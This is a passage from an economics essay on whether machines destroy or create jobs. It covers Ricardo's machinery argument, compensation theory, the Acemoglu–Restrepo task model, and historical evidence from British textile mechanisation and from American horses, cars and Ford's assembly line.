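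His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. This replaces the £13,000 and leaves a £2,000 profit, which the capitalist consumes.

One year, he has half the workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, and if the remaining workers can produce £7,500 worth of goods a year with the machine, his profit is still £2,000. But he can employ only 42 of every 100 workers he had before. Ricardo concluded that a country's net produce (profit and rent) can hold steady or grow while its gross produce, on which employment depends, shrinks.

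Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), restated the example in numbers of people. A capitalist has 26 workers, of whom 20 produce the goods that all 26 live on and 6 produce goods for the capitalist. Ten of the 20 spend a year building a machine. With the machine, 7 people can then produce enough for 13 to live on. The capitalist now needs only those 7 and the 6 who produce his goods, so he gets the same goods as before with 13 workers instead of 26.

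McCulloch was indignant and told Ricardo that such a public change of mind damaged the reputation of economics. He also objected, as Ishii recounts, that nobody would tie up money in a machine that earned only the same profit as before, since fashions might change and make it worthless. Firms bought machines to produce more cheaply, he argued, and competition would then lower prices and raise output. In practice, McCulloch wrote, machines "never lessen, but always augment gross produce".

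This is a good reason to doubt that Ricardo's case is typical, but it doesn't show that the case is impossible. A machine can raise profit enough to cover the risk and still reduce the number of workers an employer can pay. Later economists also disagreed about the argument. According to Ishii, Knut Wicksell was among those who thought it inconsistent with an efficient market, while Paul Samuelson defended the chapter.

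Ricardo himself limited the claim. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought inventions usually came gradually and affected how people invested new savings more than they drew money out of existing jobs. Cheaper goods would also let the capitalist save more of his profit and hire again. The capitalist in the example needs another £7,500 for wages to rehire everyone. If lower prices let him live on half his profit and he spends the rest on hiring, this will take about seven years. Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery, because he thought the capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

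Marx went further than Ricardo, using the example of a carpet manufacturer who dismisses 50 of 100 workers, each paid £30 a year, and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery, leaving no money to hire anyone else. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ at most about 16 of the 50. But this calculation covers only the year of purchase. If the machinery lasts ten years, the manufacturer also saves £1,500 in wages in each of the next nine, and can use that money, less the cost of upkeep, to cut prices or invest.

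The manufacturer doesn't have to do either. Corrocher and colleagues point out that pessimistic firms may postpone investment, and that owners may spend the profit on luxuries instead. When firms do invest, they may buy more labour-saving machines. Even if the investment eventually comes, new machines keep arriving in the meantime, so some people may always be waiting for replacement jobs.

### Lower wages

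Workers who lose their jobs compete for other jobs, which can push wages down until employers find it worthwhile to hire them. Ricardo used this argument to reassure McCulloch in 1820, before changing his own mind. He reasoned that if one employer installed a steam engine because it was slightly cheaper than labour, and wages then fell, no other employer would have a reason to copy him.

Suppose a machine costs $35,000 a year and replaces a worker who costs $36,000. The first few firms buy it, the dismissed workers look for jobs, and the wage falls to $34,000. The remaining firms now keep their workers, and some may hire more. This route fails if the machine costs only $5,000 a year, because no wage that people could live on would compete with it.

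Lower wages can also fail to restore jobs if every firm cuts pay, because most customers then have less to spend. A single firm can cut pay without losing many customers, since few of them work there. Corrocher and colleagues take this objection from Keynes and conclude that total employment can rise or fall. Even when employment does recover by this route, it does so only because workers earn less.

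### New products

Each route so far begins with a process innovation, a way of making the same thing with less labour. A product innovation, such as the telephone, is a new or better thing to sell, and it can create jobs without first removing any. Corrocher and colleagues argue that economists who study only machines and efficiency overlook product innovation.

They also caution that a new product creates few jobs if people spend little on it, or if it mainly takes sales from an older product, as film streaming took sales from video shops. They add that one firm's new product can be another firm's labour-saving process. An industrial robot, for example, is a new product for the company that builds it, but it lets the carmaker that buys it employ fewer welders.

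Marx used the 1861 census of England and Wales to gauge the importance of new industries. Gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people, about 1.2 per cent of the 8 million he counted as available for work or engaged in business, and far fewer than the 1.2 million domestic servants. His figures show that new industries can still be small when displaced workers need jobs. But they cover a single year, so they do not show how much those industries would grow. They also leave out people in other trades whose work depended on the new industries, such as the ironworkers who made rails.

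A job in a new industry offsets a lost one only if the labour-saving machine helped to create it. For example, a photographer's job in 1861 would offset a lost weaving job if mechanised weaving had made cloth cheaper and so left people with more money for portraits.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) combines several of these routes in one model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales.

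Automation transfers some tasks from people to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. They call this the productivity effect. Inventing new tasks that people do better than machines, such as database design, has a productivity effect too, but it also brings work back to people, which they call the reinstatement effect.

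The balance between these effects follows from an identity:

total wages = value added × labour's share of value added

Automation raises value added but lowers labour's share. Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million, of which 60 per cent goes to workers. If automation cuts their share to 57 per cent, value added has to grow by 5.3 per cent to keep total wages at $60 million. New tasks raise both value added and labour's share, so in this model they always increase the demand for labour.

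Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the main threat to employment comes from "so-so technologies", which are only slightly better or cheaper than the workers they replace, rather than from brilliant ones. Suppose a call centre can replace 50 agents, each costing $40,000 a year, with one of two systems. The first costs $39,000 a year per agent replaced and the second costs $10,000. Both displace 50 people, but the first saves $50,000 a year, enough to pay for about one job elsewhere, while the second saves $1.5 million, enough for 37. Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated customer service as a likely example of so-so technology, since many people consider it worse than speaking to a person.

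The comparison leaves out the jobs of the people who build and run the systems. The call centre pays $1.95 million a year for the expensive system and $500,000 for the cheap one, so the expensive system could support more jobs at its supplier. But the so-so system offsets the fewest job losses when most of its price goes to energy, imported equipment or profits that the owners do not spend.

Whether a machine counts as so-so also depends on wages. If the agents cost $80,000 each, the $39,000 system would save more than $2 million a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. In those three countries, production workers are becoming scarce as the population ages.

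Restrepo later set out a version of the model in which firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, and automation raises the average wage even if the cost saving is small. A group of workers can still lose pay and employment, but only if the saving is small and they cannot easily move to other tasks. If they can move easily, wages rise for everyone. The model assumes that people spend all of the extra income, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that dismissed workers stop buying.

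Corrocher and colleagues think the task model largely restates the old compensation theory in formal terms. Its productivity effect works through lower prices and higher real incomes, and its reinstatement effect resembles the creation of jobs through new products. They object that "new tasks" is too narrow, because products such as the car created whole industries and new demand as well as extra tasks. Restrepo's version of the model partly answers this objection by treating new products as a separate source of demand for labour.

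Acemoglu and Restrepo also used their model to estimate how the balance has shifted in the American private sector. They measure labour demand as total wages per head of population, adjusted for inflation.

| Average yearly contribution to labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth in labour demand, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

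In the first period, reinstatement almost exactly balanced displacement. In the second, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and productivity, which could have made up the difference, grew more slowly. The figures are consistent with a growing share of so-so automation, but Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe tasks moving between people and machines. When changes in wages and the cost of capital could not explain a change in an industry's labour share, they counted a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If firms gained more power to raise prices above costs, for example, labour's share would fall and this method would count the fall as displacement. The estimates also measure total pay, not the number of jobs that automation removed or new tasks created.

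## What happened to employment when textile production was mechanised?

Textile machinery is a common example in arguments that machines create more jobs than they remove. The journalist Henry Hazlitt gave much-repeated figures in a chapter of his 1946 book, which the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *The Curse of Machinery* (1964). According to Hazlitt, England had 5,200 cotton spinners and 2,700 cotton weavers, 7,900 people in total, when Richard Arkwright invented his cotton-spinning machinery in 1760. He reports that a parliamentary inquiry in 1787 found 320,000 people in the two trades.

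The British cotton industry took on a great many people as it mechanised. But the figure of 7,900 cotton workers before mechanisation is far too low, and the before-and-after comparison leaves out the hundreds of thousands of women and children who spun wool and flax by hand, most of whom lost that work.

### The source of the 7,900

Hazlitt almost certainly took the figures from David A. Wells's *Recent Economic Changes* (1889), which he quotes in his next paragraph. The wording is nearly the same, and both writers give the increase as 4,400 per cent, although the correct figure is about 3,950 per cent. Wells doesn't say where the 7,900 came from.

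The date is wrong too. Arkwright patented his spinning machine, the water frame, in 1769 and had his first water-powered mill built in 1771, according to The Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century Britain.

Import records can be used to check the figure of 5,200 spinners. Britain imported an average of 2.2 million pounds of raw cotton a year in 1716–20, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, by the historian William Cunningham. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider used old account books to estimate that a full-time hand spinner spun 2.5 pounds of cotton a week, or about 125 pounds in a 50-week year. At that rate, 5,200 spinners could spin 650,000 pounds a year, less than a third of what Britain was importing forty years before Hazlitt's starting date. Spinning all of those imports would have taken about 17,000 people, rising to about 38,000 by 1771–75,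 when imports averaged 4.8 million pounds a year.

There are also fewer than two spinners per weaver in Hazlitt's figures, although a hand-loom weaver generally needed several to keep the loom supplied. This may be partly because English "cotton" cloth of the time usually had linen lengthwise threads, so some of the people who spun for cotton weavers were linen spinners.

A fortyfold rise in workers is also hard to reconcile with the supply of cotton. Imports in 1786–90 were less than twelve times those of 1716–20, and by then machines let each spinner handle far more. Parliament also contributed to the growth when it repealed a law against cotton cloth in 1774, allowing Arkwright to take full advantage of his invention.

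Hazlitt's claim about stockings is even less plausible. He wrote that by the end of the nineteenth century the industry employed at least a hundred people for each one at the beginning, where Wells had said "probably". Both mention 50,000 stocking-knitters in the early period. A hundred times that number would be 5 million, about ten times the workforce of Britain's cotton mills in 1878.

### The hand spinners

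Before mechanisation, spinning was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. Women and children did most of it at home around farm work, and relied on it in winter. William Radcliffe, a cotton manufacturer, recalled in *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry* that textile work let anyone aged seven to eighty earn one to three shillings a week without asking the parish for help.

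Historians disagree about how many people spun yarn. Craig Muldrew estimated that more than a million women and children were spinning by 1750. Humphries and Schneider cite a calculation of 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s. But *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) puts the number needed in 1750 at more than 500,000, if all worked full time. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 journal article, gives a figure of about 700,000 around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population.

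Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how fast people worked. Humphries and Schneider divide the supply of fibre by the amount each person could spin, so a lower output per spinner raises the estimated number of spinners. Many historians had assumed about a pound a day, but the account books show that only the best spinners managed four pounds a week. The estimates also treat the number of people who spun as if it were the number of full-time jobs, although many spinners worked only part of the year.

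Even the lowest estimate is more than sixty times Hazlitt's 7,900. If 38,000 people could have spun all the cotton imported in the early 1770s, only about one hand spinner in twenty worked with cotton. Hazlitt's example therefore covers the fibre in which mechanisation could eliminate the fewest jobs and add the most.

Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, according to Schneider. With output held constant, that would remove 99 per cent of the jobs, so the direct effect was the loss of nearly all 700,000. Machines took over cotton spinning first, and wool and flax later. Radcliffe wrote that in his district, between 1770 and 1788, cotton spinning replaced wool spinning and almost all linen spinning, and nearly all the hand-wheels ended up in "lumber-rooms". Cotton therefore grew partly at the expense of other fibres, a form of business stealing that would appear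 as a gain in a count of cotton workers.

There were far fewer new factory jobs than old ones. Schneider finds that less than 1 per cent of the population held them in the 1851 census, and that more than half of those who did were men and boys. The jobs were also in different places. Hand spinning was common in East Anglia and the West Country, whereas Burn's *Number of Cotton Factories in Great Britain, 1787 and 1835*, a table from 1847, lists 41 cotton mills in Lancashire and 22 in Derbyshire in 1787. Mill owners in remote valleys had trouble finding workers, and many took orphans from parish authorities. Two-thirds of Arkwright's more than 1,000 workers were children. Factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had usually earned, but a mother in Suffolk could not easily move to Derbyshire for the work.

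Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared more than 200 written sources on whether women could find work. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young reported that work for women was widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes, and 1,563 of them replied. About 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Some parishes, including some of the 34 per cent, reported only seasonal work.

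Schneider also matched places that appear in both surveys. More than 40 per cent had spinning around 1770, but none reported it in the 1830s, when half had little or only irregular work for women. This is better evidence than the national comparison because it follows the same places over time.

The parish evidence still doesn't isolate the effect of the machines. Humphries and Schneider point out that demand for farm labour was falling in the same decades. The population was also growing, so some of these parishes would have been short of work even if hand spinning had survived. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and women had relied on spinning most when farms had no work. The evidence that mechanisation caused lasting unemployment is strong, although some of the 700,000 certainly found other work and nobody can say how many were affected.

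The effect on pay is less clear. According to Cunningham, spinners in the eastern counties were earning 4 old pence a day in the 1780s, down from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier. Humphries and Schneider found that most spinners had earned only 3 or 4 pence a day throughout the century, and that outside observers tended to report higher figures than employers' accounts did. If they are right, spinners lost less in daily pay than Cunningham thought, and more of the harm came from being out of work.

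### Babbage's count in Stockport

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, made one of the first attempts to count both losses and gains. In late 1832 he added a chapter on machinery and the demand for labour to the second edition of *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*. He believed that better machines almost always eventually increased the demand for labour, but he admitted that nobody had collected the facts needed to settle the question. He asked for regular records of the workers, machines and wages in each trade.

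His best figures came from 65 factories in Stockport, a cotton town near Manchester, during the change from hand-looms to steam-driven power-looms.

| | 1822 | 1832 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | 2,800 | 800 | −2,000 |
| People working power-looms | 657 | 3,059 | +2,402 |
| People preparing the thread | 98 | 388 | +290 |
| Total | 3,555 | 4,247 | +692 |

Babbage wrote that the total had risen by about a third, but his figures show a rise of only a fifth.

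These figures also allow a rough estimate of the direct effect. Babbage assumed that a power-loom did the work of three hand-looms. If each hand weaver had one loom, the factories could make about 3.25 times as much cloth in 1832 as in 1822. At 1832 output per worker, they could have made the 1822 quantity with about 1,300 people. The direct effect was therefore a loss of about 2,250 jobs, and the growth in output added about 2,940.

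These results cover 65 factories, so they correspond to the frame factory in the ledger and not to the whole country. Most hand-loom weavers worked at home, and some may have lost customers to factories in Stockport. The new jobs also went to different people. Working a hand-loom took strength, but power-loom factories could employ women and young people from fifteen to seventeen, so a household might have lost a father's wage while gaining a daughter's.

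Babbage thought the count left out an even larger gain, the skilled work of building factories, looms and steam engines, but he had no figures for it.

### Baines's 724,000

Three years later the journalist Edward Baines estimated employment in the whole British cotton trade. The Victorian Web reproduces his figures.

| Branch | Workers |
|---|---|
| Spinning and weaving factories | 237,000 |
| Hand-loom weaving | 250,000 |
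| Lace-making and embroidery | 159,000 |
| Hosiery | 33,000 |
| Calico printing | 45,000 |
| Total | 724,000 |

Some of these numbers are only careful guesses. To estimate the number of calico printers, Baines took the trade's total wages in 1830, about £1 million, and assumed an average wage of 10 shillings a week, which gave 38,460 workers. He then raised this to 45,000 because the government had since abolished a tax on printed cloth. An average wage of 12 shillings would have given about 32,000 workers before that adjustment.

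Only a third of the 724,000 worked in spinning and weaving factories, so a count of mill workers would have missed most of the employment in cotton. But even the full total is only slightly larger than Schneider's estimate of hand spinners in 1770, when the population was little more than half as large. The two figures don't cover the same work, since Baines left out wool and linen, and Schneider left out weavers.

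Baines then listed people outside these branches who also depended on cotton. They included bleachers, dyers, machine-makers, clerks, packers, sailors, cotton growers in America, India and Brazil, and workers who supplied coal, bricks and timber. He also included the farmers who fed the cotton workers and the shopkeepers who served them. He wrote that all of these people "would be thrown out of bread" if the industry failed.

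The list is a good guide to where indirect effects can occur, and Baines sensibly did not quantify it. But people can depend on an industry without owing their jobs to its machines. A farmer who sold wheat to a mill worker in 1835 might have sold it to a hand spinner in 1770, and some of the sailors who carried cotton would otherwise have carried other cargoes.

### The hand-loom weavers

Hand weavers, the largest group in Baines's table, used no new machine. Early spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so demand for weavers rose. These added jobs were a downstream gain, like the fitters' jobs in the ledger.

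Weaving was a very good job for a time. Payments for cotton weaving rose to an "unprecedented figure" in the years of peace before the wars with revolutionary France, according to Cunningham. Farm labourers left the land to weave, and farmers had to raise wages to keep enough workers. Some of the new weaving jobs therefore went to people who already had work, although the labourers who stayed on the farms earned more. Few went to the women who had lost their spinning work, since the weavers were mostly men in the northern textile districts, as Humphries and Schneider note.

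The power-loom then did to weavers what the water frame had done to spinners, but more slowly. Babbage gives estimates for England and Scotland:

| | 1820 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-looms | about 240,000 | about 240,000 |
| Power-looms | 14,000 | 55,000 |

The 41,000 additional power-looms could do the work of 123,000 hand-looms, so they accounted for all the growth in weaving during the decade. Babbage described weavers' wages and employment throughout those years as "very precarious", and Cunningham wrote that weavers sank from "unusual comfort" into "terrible privation". A count of weavers' jobs would have missed this harm because the number of hand-looms did not fall.

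Machines did not take over weaving until about 1851, according to *The Influence of Machinery Upon Employment*, an 1893 article by the economist John A. Hobson. Cotton hand-loom weaving grew rapidly as an occupation and then almost disappeared, all within about seventy years. Someone who began weaving during the boom could spend most of a working life in the decline. A study that compared employment only before and after the whole period would show neither the temporary gain nor the decades of poverty.

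Hobson thought weavers kept up this "irregular and ill-paid work" because they were ignorant and unable to adapt. The Stockport figures suggest another reason. The jobs that replaced theirs were in factories that could hire women and teenagers, so older men had little other work to move to.

Babbage asked whether workers were better off if a machine displaced them quickly or slowly. He argued that quick displacement caused more intense suffering but for a shorter time, because workers would see that they couldn't compete and would learn another trade. The weavers' long decline fits his view of slow displacement, but the spinners are a counterexample to his view of quick displacement. Machines soon made it hopeless to spin cotton by hand, but spinners could only change trades if there was another one nearby, and many parishes still had too little work for women in the 1830s.

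Hand weavers in the Saxon city of Chemnitz went through the same change later. In 1875 the city had 4,519 master weavers, who each employed one to ten others at home. An American consul quoted by Wells reported that by 1886 many had become factory hands, and that younger workers were replacing them as the weavers' eyesight failed. Wells also cites reports that the general standard of living in German factory towns had never been higher, which could be true even though the weavers were in distress.

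### Cotton cloth in the United States

Employment in American cotton mills grew for a century or more before it declined. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen used up to 200 years of data on the cotton, steel and car industries to compare the number of production workers with output per worker and consumption per head. In all three industries, employment rose as productivity grew, then fell as productivity continued to grow. The rise in steel employment also lasted a century or more.

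Bessen (2019) attributes the reversal to falling elasticity of demand, since price cuts brought few extra sales once people had most of the cloth they wanted. A simple model of consumer demand reproduces the rise and fall of employment in each industry. Bessen concludes in *Automation and Jobs* that new technology may cause some industries to grow and others to shrink, and that workers may have to make difficult moves between them even if it does not cause mass unemployment.

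According to Wells, output per American cotton worker rose nearly fourfold between 1831 and 1880, so a given amount of cloth took just over a quarter of the labour. Over the same period, the price of cloth fell by 60 per cent and consumption per head more than doubled.

Without population growth, employment would have fallen by almost half, because output per worker grew about twice as fast as consumption per head. But the population nearly quadrupled, so total consumption rose about eightfold, enough for employment to double. The figures imply an elasticity of about 0.8, too low for price cuts to have maintained employment without population growth. Some of the increase in consumption must also have come from higher incomes.

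This doesn't refute Bessen, whose data start earlier, when cloth was more expensive and demand was probably more elastic. American mills also replaced imported and homemade cloth, so their sales could grow faster than consumption. Still, growing employment in an automating industry does not prove that automation created the jobs, because a larger population would have needed more cloth, and more workers to make it, even with the old machines.

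Counts that begin with factory workers can also overstate the growth in employment because, like Hazlitt's figures, they leave out people who had spun and woven at home.

Imports also contributed to the later fall in employment. They took customers from American mills in the twentieth century, so part of the decline would have happened even if demand for cloth had kept growing.

### The decline in Britain

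British textile employment peaked as a share of the workforce much earlier. Hobson took the following percentages from census figures compiled by the social researcher Charles Booth.

| Share of working population | 1841 | 1851 | 1861 | 1871 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles and dyeing | 9.1% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| Clothing | 7.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Transport | 2.2% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
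| Dealing (trade) | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, because the working population was growing. The number of cotton factory workers rose 46 per cent, from 330,924 in 1850 to 482,903 in 1878, while the numbers of spindles and looms more than doubled. Hobson also reports that the number of textile and dyeing workers fell from 462,400 in 1861 to 396,400 in 1881. But those totals are much too small to match his percentages, since 396,400 people would be 8.2 per cent of a workforce of under 5 million. They probably cover only part of the industry.

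Hobson did not think the earlier growth was typical of mechanisation. Cheap transport had helped to open vast new markets abroad for British cloth. If Britain had made cloth only for itself, he argued, textile machinery would have caused "a considerable net displacement of textile labor", even allowing for a larger population and greater consumption at home.

Hobson had no way to test this, and it is hard to separate the effect of the machines from the effect of exports, since foreigners bought the cloth because the machines had made it cheap. But he was right that one country's experience cannot be a model for every country. Britain had a large share of the world's cotton exports, and countries could not all increase their shares at once.

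### Jobs gained and lost outside the mills

Machine building was the most obvious source of offsetting jobs. Hobson found that the demand for labour in machinery, shipbuilding and metalworking grew "by leaps and bounds" between 1841 and 1861. After that, the share of workers in these industries rose only slightly, and part of that rise came from Britain's growing machine exports, which depended on mechanisation in other countries.

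Some of the workers who went to build machines already had good jobs. Babbage describes a rush to buy machines for making bobbin net, a kind of lace, after a patent on them expired in the early 1820s. The buyers included butchers, bakers and a few clergymen. Nottingham's machine-makers could not fill all their orders, so they offered about 40 shillings a week to clockmakers who earned 25 shillings in Birmingham, and almost all of Birmingham's journeymen clockmakers left.

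This is a clear case of crowding out, since each clockmaker who moved to Nottingham left an empty post in Birmingham. The Birmingham employers eventually won workers back by raising wages and making machine parts themselves. The boom was also short, because so much net reached the market that its price collapsed, ruining many of the new owners.

But the lace trade itself kept growing. By 1831, a trade that had not existed twenty years earlier paid wages to more than 200,000 people, according to an estimate that Babbage quotes. In that estimate, most of them worked outside the net factories, for example as embroiderers.

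Clothing was another downstream industry. Its share of British workers rose from 7.8 to 10.3 per cent in the 1840s, as cheap cloth gave tailors and dressmakers more to sew. The share then fell in every decade up to 1881. The sewing machine arrived in those years and may explain part of the fall.

The combined share of workers in transport and dealing rose from 7.5 per cent in 1841 to 13.4 per cent in 1881. Hobson had "no question" that part of this rise was an indirect result of machine production, since the extra goods had to be moved and sold. Much of it had little to do with textiles, though, because Britain was also building railways and importing more of its food, which created transport jobs too.

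The mills also needed raw cotton. British imports rose from 4.8 million lb a year in the early 1770s to 136 million lb in 1810. The American South became the main supplier, and enslaved people grew most of its cotton. Baines lists cotton growers among the people the industry supported, but an economist who includes enslaved people's work in the offsetting jobs is counting unpaid, forced labour as a benefit of the machines.

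India had exported cotton cloth to Europe since the seventeenth century. By 1832, Babbage wrote, British ships were carrying Indian cotton to Lancashire and returning the finished cloth to India, where it sold for less than Indian producers could make it. He presented this as a benefit of Britain's machines to distant countries, and Indian buyers did get cheaper cloth. British trade policy also helped to open the Indian market by favouring Lancashire's goods over India's. Baines included Indian cotton growers among the people who depended on the British industry, but he did not subtract the Indian spinners and weavers who lost their customers to it.

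## What happened to employment when vehicles and the way they are made changed?

Cotton mills made an existing product more cheaply, but the car was a new product. It created jobs making, fuelling and repairing vehicles, and took work from people who drove, stabled and shod horses. Later, the moving assembly line and then the electric motor changed how much labour each car needed. Estimates of job losses and gains vary widely in all three cases, mostly because analysts count different jobs or make different assumptions about what would have happened without the change.

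### From horses to cars

In 1900 about 924,000 Americans, roughly 3 per cent of the workforce, worked in the main horse trades. The figure for carriage making comes from Hopkins and Bond's *Carriages And Wagons*, and the figure for blacksmiths from the U.S. Census Bureau. The others are census figures listed in Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age*.

| Trade | People in 1900 |
|---|---|
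| Teamsters, draymen and hackmen (drivers of wagons and cabs) | 538,933 |
| Blacksmiths and forgemen | about 220,000 |
| Carriage and wagon making | 66,842 |
| Hostlers (stable hands) | 64,929 |
| Livery stable keepers | 33,656 |

The total leaves out harness makers and the farmers who grew hay and oats, but it includes blacksmiths who never shod a horse.

Most of these jobs eventually disappeared. The number of blacksmiths and forgemen fell from 238,000 in 1910 to 60,000 in 1950, and only 22,000 teamsters remained in 1960. Carriage makers had little warning. Carriage production fell by 4 per cent between 1904 and 1909, then by 86 per cent between 1909 and 1921, according to an output index from the NBER, an American economic research organisation.

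The car did not cause all of the losses in carriage making. More than 90,000 people worked in the trade in 1890, according to Microsoft's account of the horse economy. If that figure covers the same kinds of firm as Hopkins and Bond's, the trade lost about a quarter of its workers in the 1890s, when there were hardly any cars, while the value of its output rose by 18 per cent. The number of wage earners fell again between 1899 and 1909, although output was about the same in both years.

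The U.S. Census Bureau blamed the car for holding back the carriage trade. But it also noted that many carriage makers had started making cars, and that it had moved those firms into the car industry's figures. If a firm switched products and kept its workers, the statistics would show jobs lost in carriages and jobs created in cars, even though nobody had changed employer.

The fall in the number of teamsters, by contrast, probably understates how much of their work motor vehicles took over. Their numbers were still rising quickly before the car, from just over 120,000 in 1870 to 368,000 in 1890, and without motor vehicles there would probably have been many more of them in 1950 than in 1900.

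The gains were much larger than the losses. The next table adds up the census occupations that most clearly depended on motor vehicles.

| Occupation | 1910 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, taxi and truck drivers | 46,000 | 1,808,000 |
| Car mechanics | not listed separately | 693,000 |
| Owners and managers of car dealers, filling stations and garages | 12,000 | 391,000 |
| Machine operators and assemblers in car and parts factories | 21,000 | 371,000 |
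| Service-station and parking attendants | none listed | 253,000 |
| Total | 79,000 | 3,516,000 |

These occupations made up 6 per cent of the workforce in 1950. Many other jobs depended partly on motor vehicles, such as those of about 111,000 operators of excavators and road-building machinery, 127,000 operatives in rubber factories and 48,000 in oil refineries. The figures are approximate. The U.S. Census Bureau warns in *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* that many of its historical series show general trends rather than exact changes.

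The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, published a much larger estimate in 2017. It estimated that the car created about 7.5 million American jobs between 1910 and 1950 and destroyed about 600,000, a net gain of 6.9 million. It counted jobs far beyond the car factories, including those at suppliers, dealers and filling stations and in road transport. The occupations in the table account for less than half of its total, so most of the gain must come from jobs less closely connected to cars.

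The institute subtracted job losses from gains, but the net effect also depends on how many of the new jobs, or similar ones, would have existed without the car. In 1900, people who drove wagons and cabs for a living made up nearly 1.9 per cent of the workforce. If that share had stayed the same, there would have been about 1.1 million of them in 1950, compared with the 1.8 million people who drove buses, taxis and trucks that year. On that assumption, about 60 per cent of the driving jobs would have existed anyway, with horses. The true share could be higher or lower, because moving the same freight by wagon would have taken far more drivers but would also have cost more, so customers would have sent less.

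The car may well have raised total employment, but a count of the people who work with cars doesn't measure the increase. The American workforce grew by 21.7 million people between 1910 and 1950, mainly because the population grew. Without the car, most of the people who became mechanics and filling-station attendants would have looked for other work, and motorists would have spent their money on other things.

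Such a count can also miss job losses outside the horse trades. For example, the number of street railway motormen and conductors fell from about 127,000 in 1920 to 39,000 in 1950 (the figures include bus conductors), as passengers moved to cars and buses.

Supporters of the car industry made even broader claims. A 1939 newspaper item, Papers Past's *Motor Industry*, reported an estimate that one in seven American production workers owed their jobs directly or indirectly to motor vehicles, and said the industry used 20 per cent of the country's steel. The jobs estimate is a gross count, because it includes some steelworkers who would still have had work making steel for railway wagons and streetcars if people had travelled in those instead.

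### Ford's assembly line

The assembly line was a new way of making the same cars. In 1913 workers at Ford still put together each Model T chassis in one place, which took an average of 12 hours and 28 minutes of labour, by Henry Ford's account. In an experiment, a rope and windlass pulled the chassis along while six assemblers travelled with it, picking up parts from piles on the way, which cut the time to 5 hours and 50 minutes. By the spring of 1914, Ford had raised the line to waist height and divided the work into smaller steps, and a chassis took 1 hour and 33 minutes, about an eighth of the labour needed to assemble it in one place.

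Ford also cut its prices, and sales grew rapidly. The table uses the company's production figures, with the slowest assembly time assumed for all of the first year and the fastest for all of the second.

| | 1912–13 | 1916–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a touring car | $600 | $360 |
| Cars built | 168,220 | 785,432 |
| Labour per chassis | 12 h 28 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Total chassis-assembly labour | 2.10 million hours | 1.22 million hours |

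If output had stayed constant, the assembly line would have cut chassis-assembly work from 2.10 million hours to 0.26 million, a direct loss of 1.84 million. Higher output restored 0.96 million of those hours, so chassis-assembly work fell by 42 per cent even though Ford built nearly five times as many cars. To keep all the assemblers busy, production would have had to grow eightfold, to about 1.35 million cars a year, which Ford did not reach until the 1920s.

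These sales figures imply a price elasticity of about 3, but the true figure was probably lower. Rising incomes and better roads would also have raised sales, and because other goods were becoming more expensive, the price of a Ford fell more relative to them than it did in dollars.

Yet Ford's total workforce grew from about 14,000 in 1914 to more than 200,000 in the mid-1920s. Chassis assembly had always been a small part of the work. The 2.10 million hours spent on it in 1912–13 would have occupied fewer than 1,000 people, while thousands of others cast engine blocks, machined parts and built bodies. That other work also became more efficient, but not eight times as efficient in a single year, so higher sales could create jobs there. A study of chassis assemblers alone would have found a large loss of work even though Ford was hiring.

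The growth in Ford's workforce overstates the number of new jobs. Ford took over work it had once bought from suppliers, and it acquired mines, forests and a railway, so some of its employees were doing jobs that had previously belonged to other companies. Ford also claimed another 200,000 jobs at its dealers and service stations and 200,000 at outside suppliers. Without Ford, some of those dealers would have sold another make of car.

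Ford also took customers from its competitors. In 1914 about 13,000 Ford workers built nearly as many cars as some 66,000 workers at all other American carmakers combined. When buyers chose a Ford over a rival's car, more than four jobs could have been lost elsewhere for each job their purchases supported at Ford. This is an extreme case, because the rivals' cars were often larger and more elaborate, and many Ford buyers would not otherwise have bought a car at all.

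To include these losses, an analyst has to look at the whole industry. Hazlitt did this in his 1946 book, using car employment as evidence that cheaper production can create jobs. His car industry figures do not match official ones well.

| Year | Hazlitt's figure | Wage earners in the official Census of Manufactures, one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 140,000 | 76,000 |
| 1920 | 250,000 | 343,000 |
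| 1930 | 380,000 | 447,000 |
| 1940 | 450,000 | 398,000 |

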